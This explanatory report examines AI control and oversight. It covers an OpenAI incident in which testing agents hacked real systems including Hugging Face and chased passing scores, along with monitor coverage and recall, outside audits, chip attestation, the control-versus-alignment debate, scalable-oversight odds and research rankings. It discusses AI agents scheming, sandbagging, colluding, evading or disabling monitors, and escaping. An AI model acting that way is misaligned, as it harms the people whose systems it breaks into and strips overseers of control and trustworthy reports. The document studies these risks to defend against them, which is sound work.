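If a day's delay costs $1 million and a break-in costs $200 million (both figures are invented), the company should stop whenever it thinks the probability of a break-in is above 0.5%. It shouldn't wait for convincing evidence when the possible harm is so much larger than the cost of a pause. Someone on call at the weekend is unlikely to do this calculation, and may worry more about interrupting an expensive experiment for nothing. A written rule that certain alarms stop the work automatically, until a senior person decides to restart it, would relieve the person on call of that pressure.

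Most alerts are false alarms, so a company could apply the rule only to the rarest and most serious ones, such as an isolated agent reaching the internet, and send the rest to reviewers.

### Access for outside evaluators

Outsiders can check whether a company uses the tools it claims to use, but only if the company lets them in. For the July investigation, Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The original plan was for two, and OpenAI invited them back twice as they pointed out gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. According to the investigators, it redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes.

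The investigators say they worried that if they were too harsh, other companies might not invite anyone in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right of access wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

Henry notes that the investigators couldn't run the main model involved, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore had to rely largely on what the agents had written. METR has since called for independent investigations of root causes. The Decoder reports that these would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and might take weeks or months. A company would have to preserve the model and its training records to make this possible.

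Outside evaluators gained better access in the autumn. In October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as embedded assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These terms are much better than a short visit after an incident, but the companies still chose the evaluators and set the limits.

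The practical arrangements will need work before many more people can do this. During the monitoring review, the researchers had an escort on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. That is manageable for two people, but for dozens of evaluators, companies would need secure systems that let outsiders run tests and read activations without being able to copy the model.

### Proving what is running

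Even a well-placed evaluator sees a company's systems only for a time, and can't be sure that the company runs the same model and monitor after they leave. Specialised hardware could help. Some computer chips can already produce a signed statement of the software they are running, a technique called remote attestation. To check a coding agent and its monitor, it would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a matching key that anyone can use to check its signatures.
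2. When the system starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software, which could include the model's parameters and the monitor. Changing any part of the software changes the fingerprint.
3. An auditor sends the chip a new random number, and the chip signs that number together with the fingerprint. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the evaluators tested.

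The auditor would learn whether the tested model was running with the tested monitor, and the company would not have to reveal the model's parameters. This could be most useful to rival companies or countries that want to verify each other's promises but won't share their models. Researchers call such tools hardware-enabled mechanisms. Some proposals go further, with chips that would block large workloads run without authorisation.

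Attestation works today mainly for single machines or small groups. Leading models train on many thousands of chips, and a useful proof would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. Companies also change their software constantly, so somebody would have to check and approve each new version. Ordinary cloud customers mostly trust the data center's owner, but here the owner is under suspicion and could take a chip apart to extract the key.

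Some problems would remain even with perfect chips. A company could run a second, unmonitored copy of its agent on chips the auditor doesn't know about, so auditors would also need a reliable inventory of chips. And a fingerprint identifies a program without showing that it works well, so OpenAI's July monitor would have passed such a check despite its flaws.

### Why companies leave tools unused

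Some safeguards interfere with other work. OpenAI says it disabled certain safeguards in the July tests so that the results would show the models' true abilities. That is a good reason to turn off refusals and blocking, which would have lowered the scores, but a much weaker reason to go without a monitor that only watches, since it wouldn't have stopped the agents from doing anything.

A company also bears the losses from its own delays, while much of the damage from a break-in falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. In the calculation above, a company that counts only its own losses will use too small a value for *B* and stop its agents too rarely. Competition makes delays more expensive. Casper and Mindermann say revenues from leading models grew by more than 400% in a year.

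According to Sabin, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Since several competitors made similar mistakes, the cause is more likely to be the incentives they share than unusual carelessness at OpenAI.

Liability could make companies take into account more of the harm they cause others. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena about the break-in. Disclosure may also help. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, but the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can stop following it.

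The US government has so far relied on voluntary commitments as well. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These standards could make a difference if they specify, for example, what share of agent activity a company must monitor. OpenAI already had a monitor in July, so a standard that only requires companies to have one would require nothing new of it.

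Companies have some commercial reason to adopt these tools. Casper and Mindermann note that doubts about the reliability and security of agents are holding back their adoption, so a developer that could prove its agents were under control might sell more of them.

### How to tell which shortage is larger

A simple model helps to compare the two. Suppose a company monitors a share *c* of its agents' work, the monitor has a recall of *r* on the work it reads, and staff act on a share *a* of the correct alarms. If harmful actions are spread evenly over the agents' work, the share that the company catches and acts on is:

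*c* × *r* × *a*

Raising *c* and *a* mostly requires using existing tools, while raising *r* usually requires better methods. The table uses the coverage estimates from the review of OpenAI and assumes that recall is 90% and that staff act on every correct alarm.

| Agents | Coverage | Harmful actions caught | Caught with full coverage | Caught with a perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models, low estimate | 75% | 68% | 90% | 75% |
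| Strongest models, high estimate | 94% | 85% | 90% | 94% |
| Internal Codex agents, without the fault | 99.2% | 89% | 90% | 99.2% |

At the low estimate, monitoring everything would help more than inventing a perfect monitor. Coverage of the Codex agents is nearly complete, so only a better monitor would help much there. If recall against an agent trying to evade the monitor were only 30%, a better monitor would help more in every row. The review measured coverage, but no comparable public figure exists for recall against determined evasion in real use, so this is the most important number to find out. An agent that could choose where to act would also prefer unmonitored work, which would make gaps in coverage more serious than they appear in the table.

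Incident records would provide another kind of evidence. Investigators could note whether a suitable tool existed, whether it was switched on and raised an alarm, and whether anyone acted. It would support Casper and Mindermann if most failures occurred because a tool was off or an alarm was ignored. If agents increasingly got past tools that were on and properly maintained, the methods would be the bigger problem.

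Such records would be biased, though, because people can only investigate the incidents they discover. The July agents filled a message board with tens of thousands of messages, many about cheating. An agent that could defeat the best available methods might leave nothing to investigate. The fact that known tools could have prevented most known incidents is therefore good evidence that companies should use them, but much weaker evidence that they are sufficient.

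Experiments can correct for some of this bias. An outside evaluator could run OpenAI's monitor on the July transcripts to check the claim that it would have raised the alarm a day early, then repeat the test with agents that carry out the same plans while trying to avoid detection. METR and Redwood could also spend another three weeks looking for flaws at OpenAI, now that it has patched the ones they reported. Finding only minor problems would suggest that the main shortage is one of use, while finding as many serious flaws as before would mean that patching is not keeping up.

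## Will these tools still work on more capable AI?

If OpenAI's monitoring withstood another three weeks of attack, that would show only that it can control OpenAI's current agents. Even developers of control methods don't expect them to work on every later system. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Google DeepMind's plan for guarding against its own agents, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) expect control to help with models at or moderately above human ability, but to become infeasible for vastly superintelligent ones. The AI Security Institute also writes, in *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*, that current control methods "don't reliably scale past a certain level of AI capability". Past that level, the work becomes too hard for human auditors unless the science advances.

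Control depends on labour that a developer can trust, which means people and models too weak to plot. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Joe Carlsmith sees superhuman strategies as the central difficulty. A very capable AI might follow a plan that nobody would have anticipated or could recognise while it was under way. Phuong and colleagues say that as trusted models fall behind, a company might have to use the untrusted model to monitor itself. This would need defences against collusion and sandbagging that nobody has yet developed.

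So hardly anyone disputes that control has a ceiling. People disagree about how much of the danger lies above it.

### The case against putting control first

John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that nearly all of it does:

1. The first AI systems that greatly speed up research will be roughly as able as people. They could do harm, but most of the risk of catastrophe comes later, from superintelligence.
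2. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so developers hope that the earlier systems will work it out for them.
3. The earlier systems may produce research that looks good but is wrong, without any intent to deceive. Nobody can safely test a solution by building a superintelligence to try it on, so the mistake goes unnoticed.
4. The developer believes it has solved the problem, builds the superintelligence, and loses control of it.

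Control research aims to stop deliberate subversion, so it doesn't help with step 3. Wentworth calls the faulty research "slop". Asking the AI to check its own proposal might not help either, because an argument that convinces a particular group of researchers is much easier to find than a real solution. Researchers might also establish that the AI isn't plotting against them and wrongly conclude that its results are sound.

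Wentworth does not expect today's methods to carry over to later systems. If a future model's reasoning on one problem were as long as the records of a whole society, nobody could read it all, and spot checks would mean little without the context. Some part of the reasoning would probably discuss deception even if the system as a whole were benign. The reasoning might also have little to do with what the system did, just as a charity's staff might discuss poverty all day without reducing it.

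A commenter on Wentworth's post put invented numbers on the two stages. If *a* is the risk from early systems and *b* the risk from superintelligence, the chance of surviving both is:

(1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

The commenter set *a* at 10% and *b* at 99%, and assumed a billion dollars would roughly double the odds of surviving whichever stage it was spent on. The last row of the table adds a case the commenter left out.

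| Extra billion spent on | Risk from early systems | Risk from superintelligence | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |
| Control, if it also makes alignment research succeed more often | 5% | 98% | 1.90% |

The commenter concluded that alignment and control are both worth funding. But on these figures, alignment adds 18 times as much as control, unless control also reduces the later risk. Defenders of control think it does, because using early AI safely would help people prepare for later systems.

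The table also rests on the doubtful assumption that money buys as much progress in alignment as in control. Wentworth himself says nobody has any idea how to solve the technical problems of aligning a superintelligence. The AI Security Institute is looking for ways to reward good behaviour that people can't efficiently judge, and for guarantees that the errors remaining after training won't combine to subvert what people intended. These are still research questions, but a company can start monitoring more of its agents' work next month.

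### How long control would have to hold

Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* predicts that developers will build AI useful enough to substantially reduce the risk from later systems, perhaps by speeding up research thirtyfold, before they build AI that nobody can control. Control would be useful in the period between the two. That period could be short, or never occur, if a model became far better than people at hacking, persuasion or manipulating research results.

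How long the period has to last depends on how fast the AI works. If the safeguards take *s* years to set up, and the safety research would take people *R* years without AI, then AI that speeds up research *k* times needs a total of:

*s* + *R* / *k*

In Redwood's example, setup takes three months and the research would otherwise take 30 years. AI that speeds up the research 30 times would finish in a year and three months, including setup, while AI that speeds it up 3,000 times would finish in just over three months. The much more powerful (and probably much more dangerous) system would save only about a year, so Redwood sees little reason to rush towards it.

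Redwood hoped the leading developers would have one to three years after reaching very useful AI before others created serious risks of their own. By the same formula, finishing in three years requires a speed-up of about 11 times, and finishing in one year requires 40 times. Redwood warned that a company building as fast as it could might have uncontrollable AI in less than a year.

According to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a conference that FAR.AI and Redwood held in April, several speakers planned around a timeline in which AI automates coding by mid-2028 and superintelligence arrives by mid-2029. The timeline's forecasters give only about a one-in-four chance that events will move that quickly.

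AI's progress in Go is a discouraging precedent. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Problem* that within a year AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. They expect AI to pass quickly through the human range in other fields too. Progress in research should be less abrupt, because research gives slower and vaguer feedback than a board game. But developers can measure a new model's capability much more easily than its alignment, so AI may improve faster at building its successors than at making them safe.

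### Whether anyone could trust the research

Control's defenders also have to assume that people can tell good AI-produced research from bad. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood, one of control's main proponents, replied to Wentworth that stopping early AI from escaping or sabotaging research is clearly worthwhile, and was not persuaded that control should get less than about 20% of safety effort. He counts getting useful work out of a scheming model as part of control, but not getting good research out of an honest one. So he agrees that control won't solve the slop problem on its own.

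Another defender would have early systems help build AI that is trustworthy and wise enough to take over safety research from people, which is an easier target than aligning a superintelligence. That would leave fewer problems to solve, but somebody would still have to judge when an AI deserved that much trust. The dialogue *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?* includes a suggestion that control's supporters name a specific task for controlled AI that would make much smarter systems manageable, or would make it easier for people to agree on how careful to be. One example of the latter is producing frightening demonstrations, which people can judge more easily than a theory of alignment.

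Eight months after the exchange, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had identified their disagreement but not settled it. Wentworth thinks scheming by early AI is either unlikely or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris thinks the opposite.

The evidence so far slightly favours Wentworth's view. *ControlConf 2026* reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents had found other kinds of misbehaviour but no scheming. The July agents also seem to have pursued a passing score more than power. An AI that pursues high scores has a reason to do sloppy work wherever nobody can check it, which is close to the failure Wentworth describes. But OpenAI's monitoring may have missed scheming, and control researchers have started to study these score-seeking models as well.

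### What would happen after one clear case

The defenders' other main argument is that control only has to work until developers first clearly catch a model misbehaving. Redwood Research's *Catching AIs red-handed* gives the example of several copies of a model working together to plant a security flaw in a company's software, make sure the tests miss it, and exploit it. If the company caught them, it would have strong evidence that its model was working against it. It might shut the model down, and governments might find it easier to pass laws or cooperate.

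Catching an escape attempt is valuable only if the company using the model acts on it. Suppose its safeguards catch 99% of attempts and the rest succeed. If the company stops using the model after the first catch, the total chance of an escape is 1%. If it keeps using the model and changes nothing, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds rises to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, after 100 attempts.

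The company could learn a lot from even one attempt at scheming, because it would have a real example to train probes on. In preliminary experiments that Redwood describes, probes became substantially better after a single real example. The company could also run its improved monitors over old logs to look for attempts it had missed. Redwood thinks these methods would also fail against vastly superhuman AI.

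Redwood Research has since become less confident that a company would stop. Its post *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* estimates that carrying on while learning from each attempt would add one to five times the risk the company had already taken. In the example above, that is another one to five percentage points. The post recommends that a company disclose the evidence, halt nearly all use of models at least as capable, and resume only if an independent group thinks this is the best way to reduce risk. Its author guesses that companies won't be that responsible. If they do keep using known schemers, methods that make scheming less likely become much more valuable, which strengthens the case for alignment research.

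The July break-in comes closest to testing this argument. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that within days Sam Altman was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of the model involved. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026), written for the campaign group ControlAI, cites an August Financial Times report that OpenAI had dismantled the team that judges whether its models are too dangerous. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) noted that most governments had balked at mandatory rules. But OpenAI also extended its monitoring and let in outside assessors, and US developers made voluntary commitments.

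That looks more like "patch and carry on" than "shut down". But the July agents weren't clearly pursuing a long-term plan against people, so a real case of scheming might get a stronger response. A commenter on Wentworth's post worried instead that control could prevent the small disasters that would have alarmed people into acting. Shlegeris replied that the same objection applies to alignment research, and that control also helps people catch an AI misbehaving.

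### When the overseer is weaker

Scalable oversight is an attempt to extend supervision to more capable AI. A weaker overseer, either a person or an AI, supervises a stronger system with the help of some procedure, such as having two copies of the system argue opposite sides. Developers could repeat the process by using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, would oversee the next.

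Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had models play oversight games against each other and rated them as chess players are rated. If the overseer has a rating of *G* and the system trying to defeat it has a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) / 400))

Equal players each win half the time, and a player 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots, for general ability. They then measured how much extra general ability helped the overseer and its opponent in each game. The table gives their estimates for an opponent 400 points stronger in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

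| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with other villagers, which player is secretly the enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time, so the debate result is much less encouraging than it looks. The success rate fell further as the gap grew.

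Dividing a large gap into steps can help, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer, and the task is easy enough to police that an overseer would have a 400-point advantage against an equally able opponent. If each point of general ability is worth one point in the task, the formula gives:

| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that every step succeeds |
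|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Dividing the gap into four steps works better than crossing it in one, but eight steps create too many chances to fail. If the task favours the attacker, dividing the gap doesn't help.

These figures shouldn't be read as a forecast. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated the results for longer chains. Their attackers were instructed to deceive, and the models were from early 2025 or before. In the game where models hid flaws, the flaws were often obvious to people, and stronger models won more often because more of their flaws worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. Real overseers would also have logs, access limits and probes. But even if those raised the success rate to 90% for each new generation of models, the chance of staying in control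 would fall to half after six to seven generations, or a little over three years if a new generation arrived every six months.

The paper is most useful as a guide to choosing oversight procedures. In a good procedure, the overseer starts with an advantage, and extra ability helps the overseer more than it helps the opponent. Debate and Wargames had the second property, because stronger overseers did better while stronger opponents barely improved. In a real chain of overseers, though, developers would also have to show that each overseer was aligned with them, which Casper and Mindermann consider an open problem.

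### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

An overseer with no aims of its own would have no reason to collude. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building one, called Scientist AI. One part would come up with theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm, and block the action if the chance was too high.

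The estimate should take every plausible theory into account, weighted by how likely each is:

P(harm) = sum over theories of P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

Suppose the coding agent tries to delete a folder. There is a 90% chance that the folder holds temporary files, in which case the risk of harm is 0.1%, and a 10% chance that it holds customer data, in which case the risk is 60%. The overall risk is about 6%. A guardrail with a 1% limit would block the deletion, while one that used only the most likely explanation would allow it.

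A prediction can still affect the world, for example by swaying the election it is about. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the system predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. They also expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training would have a single best solution and more computation would bring the system closer to it. They think current agents, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computation.

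The paper is a research plan, and in mid-2026 Casper and Mindermann still described the guardrail as a possibility. Nobody has shown that the guardrail can be trained at the scale of a leading model, that it would stay free of goals, or that its probabilities would be accurate when an agent was looking for actions the guardrail misjudged. It would also need to understand the agent's actions well enough to predict their effects, so it could not be much less capable than the agent.

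The limit would be hard to set. If an AI took a million actions a day, a guardrail that allowed a one-in-10,000 chance of harm per action could let through 100 harmful actions a day. To keep the expected number to one a year, the average risk per action would have to be below about one in 365 million, and probabilities that small would be hard to check. A guardrail that judges actions one at a time could also miss harm spread over many of them.

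### Safety tools that speed up the wrong research

A tool that makes powerful AI safe to use also makes it more attractive to build. Casper and Mindermann caution that oversight research isn't automatically good for safety, and they warn against "safetywashing", in which developers use safety to justify work that doesn't make anyone safer on balance. Scalable oversight could do more harm than good if it worked well enough to make a superintelligence commercially useful but not well enough to keep it safe.

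Commenters on Wentworth's post make the same objection to control. Suppose alignment needs ten more years of research and superintelligence needs five. If control let AI triple the speed of both, alignment would take about three years and four months and superintelligence about one year and eight months, so superintelligence would still arrive first. For alignment to come first, the tools have to speed it up more than capabilities, or come with an agreement to slow down.

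Shlegeris replied that this objection would count against almost anything that gives developers more options, and that control was never meant to be a complete plan. Others argued that stopping sabotage would help safety research more, because a scheming AI could more easily get away with bad work there than in capabilities research, which has clearer measures of success. They seem right about the ease of sabotage, but the motive is less certain, since an early AI might also want to sabotage capabilities research to delay a successor that could replace it.

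The objection is weaker for some tools, such as monitors that reveal misbehaviour, than for methods of getting more work out of an untrusted AI. Those methods mainly help people continue, while a monitor can also give them a reason to stop.

### Evidence that would favour each side

Researchers could test the worry about slop by giving reviewers a mixture of sound AI-written safety research and research with known, subtle errors, then counting how many errors the reviewers catch. If reviewers missed many errors, and missed more with each new model, Wentworth's case would be much stronger. If they caught nearly all the errors, even in theoretical work that no experiment could settle, it would be reasonable to rely on early AI for some of the research.

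Another useful test would repeat the oversight games with current models, attackers trained to deceive, and the tools that companies use. If the success rate fell slowly as the capability gap grew, that would suggest control could last for several generations of models, while a sudden drop would suggest that control is close to its limit. A change in how models work that made many tools obsolete at once would also suggest that the limit is close. Aryan Bhatt of Redwood warned at the April conference that this could happen if models stopped reasoning in readable text or kept learning after their release.

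If a developer caught a model clearly plotting against it and halted every model of similar ability, that would support Redwood's original argument. If it fixed the immediate problem and kept going, control would still reduce the risk from each model, but people would have less reason to expect the first catch to change much. If the leading developers stayed only a few months ahead of their competitors, even well-controlled AI might not have time to do the research that was supposed to justify using it.

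## How to decide which gaps to fill first

If control methods have only a few years to be useful, it matters which ones researchers build first. Most agendas list missing tools without ranking them. The existing rankings differ, and the easiest way to see why is to apply each ranking method to the same four gaps: capability tests, monitors, belief editing, and access control, which limits what an agent can reach or change.

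### A survey of 53 researchers

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, produced the most detailed ranking. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical safety and security research, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. They picked subjects they knew and said how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, with two statements about each area:

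- Importance: solving the area's core problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of extra funding over the next two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average answers, so the highest possible score was 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. The top-ranked area was forecasting which new abilities will appear as models get bigger, which scored 21.25 (5.00 × 4.25). The table shows the areas closest to the four gaps, with the number of ratings in brackets. The last column shows what each area would score if its tractability were 4.25.

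| Gap | Closest area in the survey | Importance | Tractability | Score | Rank | Score at 4.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 | 19.83 |
| Capability tests | Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 5 | 19.13 |
| Capability tests | Detecting hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 | 18.59 |
| Access control | Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 | 20.19 |
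| Belief editing | Targeted changes to a model's behaviour, including unlearning | 3.00 (4) | 3.00 (5) | 9.00 | 67 | 12.75 |

Two of the matches to survey entries are loose. The survey had no entry for planting beliefs, so the low score for belief editing is its score for unlearning and similar methods. Its entry on access control is mostly about protecting a model's weights, not what a coding agent may do on a company's computers. A separate entry on controlling untrusted models came 15th, with a score of 17.00.

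### How much one answer matters

The top-ranked area received only three importance ratings, all of them 5. If one of them had been a 3, the average would have been 4.33 and the score 18.42, which would have put the area sixth. A single 4 would have dropped it to third. Monitoring's rank is more reliable because nine people rated it and they largely agreed. If one of them had lowered their importance rating by two points, monitoring would have fallen only from fourth to fifth.

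The respondents also had reasons to give high ratings, since O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written important papers in these areas and asked them to rate the subjects they knew best. The answers were anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own field. All but one of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable.

An area missing from the ranking did not necessarily score badly. For example, tests of how well AI can automate AI research were left out because too few people rated them, even though they are directly relevant to how long control methods will keep working.

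A less obvious problem is that the product of the two ratings doesn't measure how much risk the money would remove. Suppose someone thinks that solving monitoring completely would prevent many disasters, and that $10 million would bring measurable progress but nothing close to a solution. They would rate monitoring highly on both questions, so it would get a high score, even though they don't expect the $10 million to prevent much harm.

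### What a larger budget would change

Access control had the biggest gap between rated importance and rated tractability of any area. Respondents thought it mattered more than monitoring but doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much. Their doubt seems reasonable, since a company may have to rebuild many of its systems to secure them properly.

If the survey had asked about $100 million over five years, access control might have ranked higher. With the other scores unchanged, it would overtake monitoring once its tractability score reached about 4.15, and at 4.25 it would tie for third place in the whole survey. The other areas would probably become more tractable too, but most of the leaders already scored above 4 out of 5, so they had less room to rise. With enough money and time, every area's tractability score would approach 5 and only importance would separate them.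 Access control would then come first among the four gaps, followed by monitoring, capability tests and belief editing.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly advise that funders with less than $10 million and two years should pay for independent capability tests, oversight tools and places to test groups of agents. They think security infrastructure needs coordinated programmes of two to five years, probably with government money.

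A definition based on money also assumes that money can buy the work. According to a remark quoted in a discussion of *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, the field's main constraint is talent rather than funding. If so, it might be better to ask how much progress ten good researchers could make in two years. That would favour areas where newcomers can learn quickly, or where skilled people from other fields, such as security engineers, can start straight away.

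### A newer ranking that counts effort and competition

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, took account of how much others are already doing. They held a workshop where 14 experts rated projects for importance, asked seven other experts to estimate the effort each would take, and searched for existing work. They then calculated:

cost-effectiveness = importance / (effort × (existing efforts + 1))

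A project gets full credit for its importance if nobody is working on it, but only a tenth of that credit if nine other efforts are already under way.

The experts ranked frameworks for managing AI agents' permissions third for importance, at 46.00, but the formula gave them a cost-effectiveness of 0.03. An online collection of AI security guides and training materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness, at 2.29, although its importance was 8.75. Dividing importance by cost-effectiveness gives effort multiplied by crowding, which was roughly 1,500 for agent permissions and about 4 for the collection of guides.

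The formula gives higher scores to cheap projects that few others have started. That is useful to someone with a small budget, but it doesn't mean a government should build the website and leave agent permissions to others. The formula also counts every existing effort equally, so ten weak attempts at agent permissions would make the field look crowded even if none of them worked. Private projects inside AI companies wouldn't count at all because the search couldn't find them.

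The importance scores are fragile too. Gekker and colleagues converted ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording they had given the experts. This treats a top rating as ten times as good as the next one down, which is a sensible way to look for exceptional projects. But if one of 14 people changes a 4 to a 5, a project's average rises by about 6.4 points. Fewer than 6 points separated first place from fifth, so one person could have moved a project from fifth to first.

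Some authors also work for companies that sell security testing or tools for overseeing agents. They disclose this, and RAND, a research organisation that took part, had independent reviewers check whether these jobs had influenced the recommendations.

### Starting from the worst threats

One can rank the dangers instead of the tools, then ask which tools would prevent the worst dangers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks. "Dangerous capabilities", which covers abilities such as deception, hacking and self-replication, tied for the most severe. On average, the experts gave it a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if developers and governments added no new safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

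They thought 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in those conditions, but only five had more than a 10% chance if people took practical precautions. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which precautions would help most or how hard they would be to develop, so a funder can use the results to identify the most serious risks, but not to choose which tools to fund.

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* is more specific. Its author ranks the goals of control roughly as follows:

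1. Prevent or catch AIs running unmonitored inside the company.
2. Get useful work from AIs without sabotage, starting with safety research that people can easily check.
3. Prevent other security failures, including an AI copying itself out of the company.
4. Prevent substantial manipulation of people.
5. Make it harder for AIs to sandbag on capability tests.
6. Get unsabotaged work on tasks that are hard to check.
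7. Prevent obvious large-scale harm outside the company, which may be very easy.

Monitors and access control rank highest on this list because they do the most to prevent the worst outcome. Capability tests are more valuable than their apparent fifth place suggests, because a company also needs them to know whether its defences against the first four threats are strong enough. Belief editing has no rank of its own and could only support the other goals.

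The order also depends on how much the company is willing to sacrifice. Redwood Research assumes a developer that would pause for about six months to reduce the risk. For a less willing developer, preventing AIs from running unmonitored might not be feasible, so getting useful work from them would come first. If a pause of more than five years were likely, stopping an AI from escaping might matter more than getting work out of it. The case for access control is therefore stronger at a company that would slow down.

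### Working out which tools depend on which

A threat list can hide the fact that one tool is useless without another. The safety-case sketches of the UK's AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, help to reveal such connections. One sketch, for training AI through debate, needs four claims to hold:

- Training has taught the system to play the debate game well.
- The game rewards correct answers.
- The system will behave much the same way after release.
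- Being correct most of the time is safe enough.

The argument fails if any one of these fails, so excellent work on the rules of the game achieves little if the system behaves differently after release. But researchers needn't solve the problems in order. UK AISI says most of them are separate enough for different people to work on at the same time, each assuming that the others will succeed. It worries that researchers will otherwise favour problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to experiment on, and neglect others that the argument depends on.

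A simple example shows why the weakest claim usually deserves attention first. Suppose a company's safety case for its coding agent needs three things to be true, and the company is 60% confident that its tests drew out the agent's full ability, 80% confident that the monitor would catch an agent with that ability, and 95% confident that the agent can't switch the monitor off. If the claims are independent, the chance that all three hold is:

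0.60 × 0.80 × 0.95 ≈ 46%

Raising confidence in the tests by ten points brings the total to 53%. Raising confidence in the monitor by ten points brings it to 51%, and making it certain that the agent can't switch off the monitor brings it to only 48%. These figures are invented, but a company could do the same calculation with its own estimates. The company should then divide each gain by the effort required, because making sure the agent can't switch off the monitor might take a week, while raising confidence in the tests might take several years.

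For the four gaps, this method favours capability tests and access control. Redwood Research's *7+ tractable directions in AI control* says that control tests depend crucially on getting a model to come up with effective attacks, which it might avoid by sandbagging. Monitors depend on access control, because an agent with permission to change its monitor can make the monitor worthless. Access control depends less on the others. A company can deny its agent access to live customer data without knowing how good the agent is at hacking, though it needs to know that to judge whether the agent could bypass the restriction.

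Belief editing requires a reliable way to tell belief from pretence, and almost nothing currently depends on belief editing, which is a reason to work on measuring beliefs first. But the gain from belief editing could be very large. Redwood Research says that teaching models false facts, if it worked well enough, "might even make control trivial". A funder could reasonably put a small share of its money into a long shot like this, and decide in advance what result would justify spending more.

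### Favouring problems with a score

Some researchers prefer to start with gaps where they can tell whether they are making progress. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Marks (2025) contrasts alignment with fields such as designing faster AI systems, where everyone agrees on what to measure. In alignment, he says, researchers argue about which methods are promising, rely on the opinions of a few leading figures, and often judge whether a project worked only by how the paper is received.

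Marks proposes a way to score new auditing tools. An AI agent would audit a standard set of models with known faults, first without the tool and then with it. The tool would count as progress if it helped the agent find more faults. A researcher who builds ways of comparing two versions of a model would then ask whether the differences they reveal help the auditor, rather than whether those differences look plausible. For example, they might help it discover that training on insecure code had made a model behave badly in other ways.

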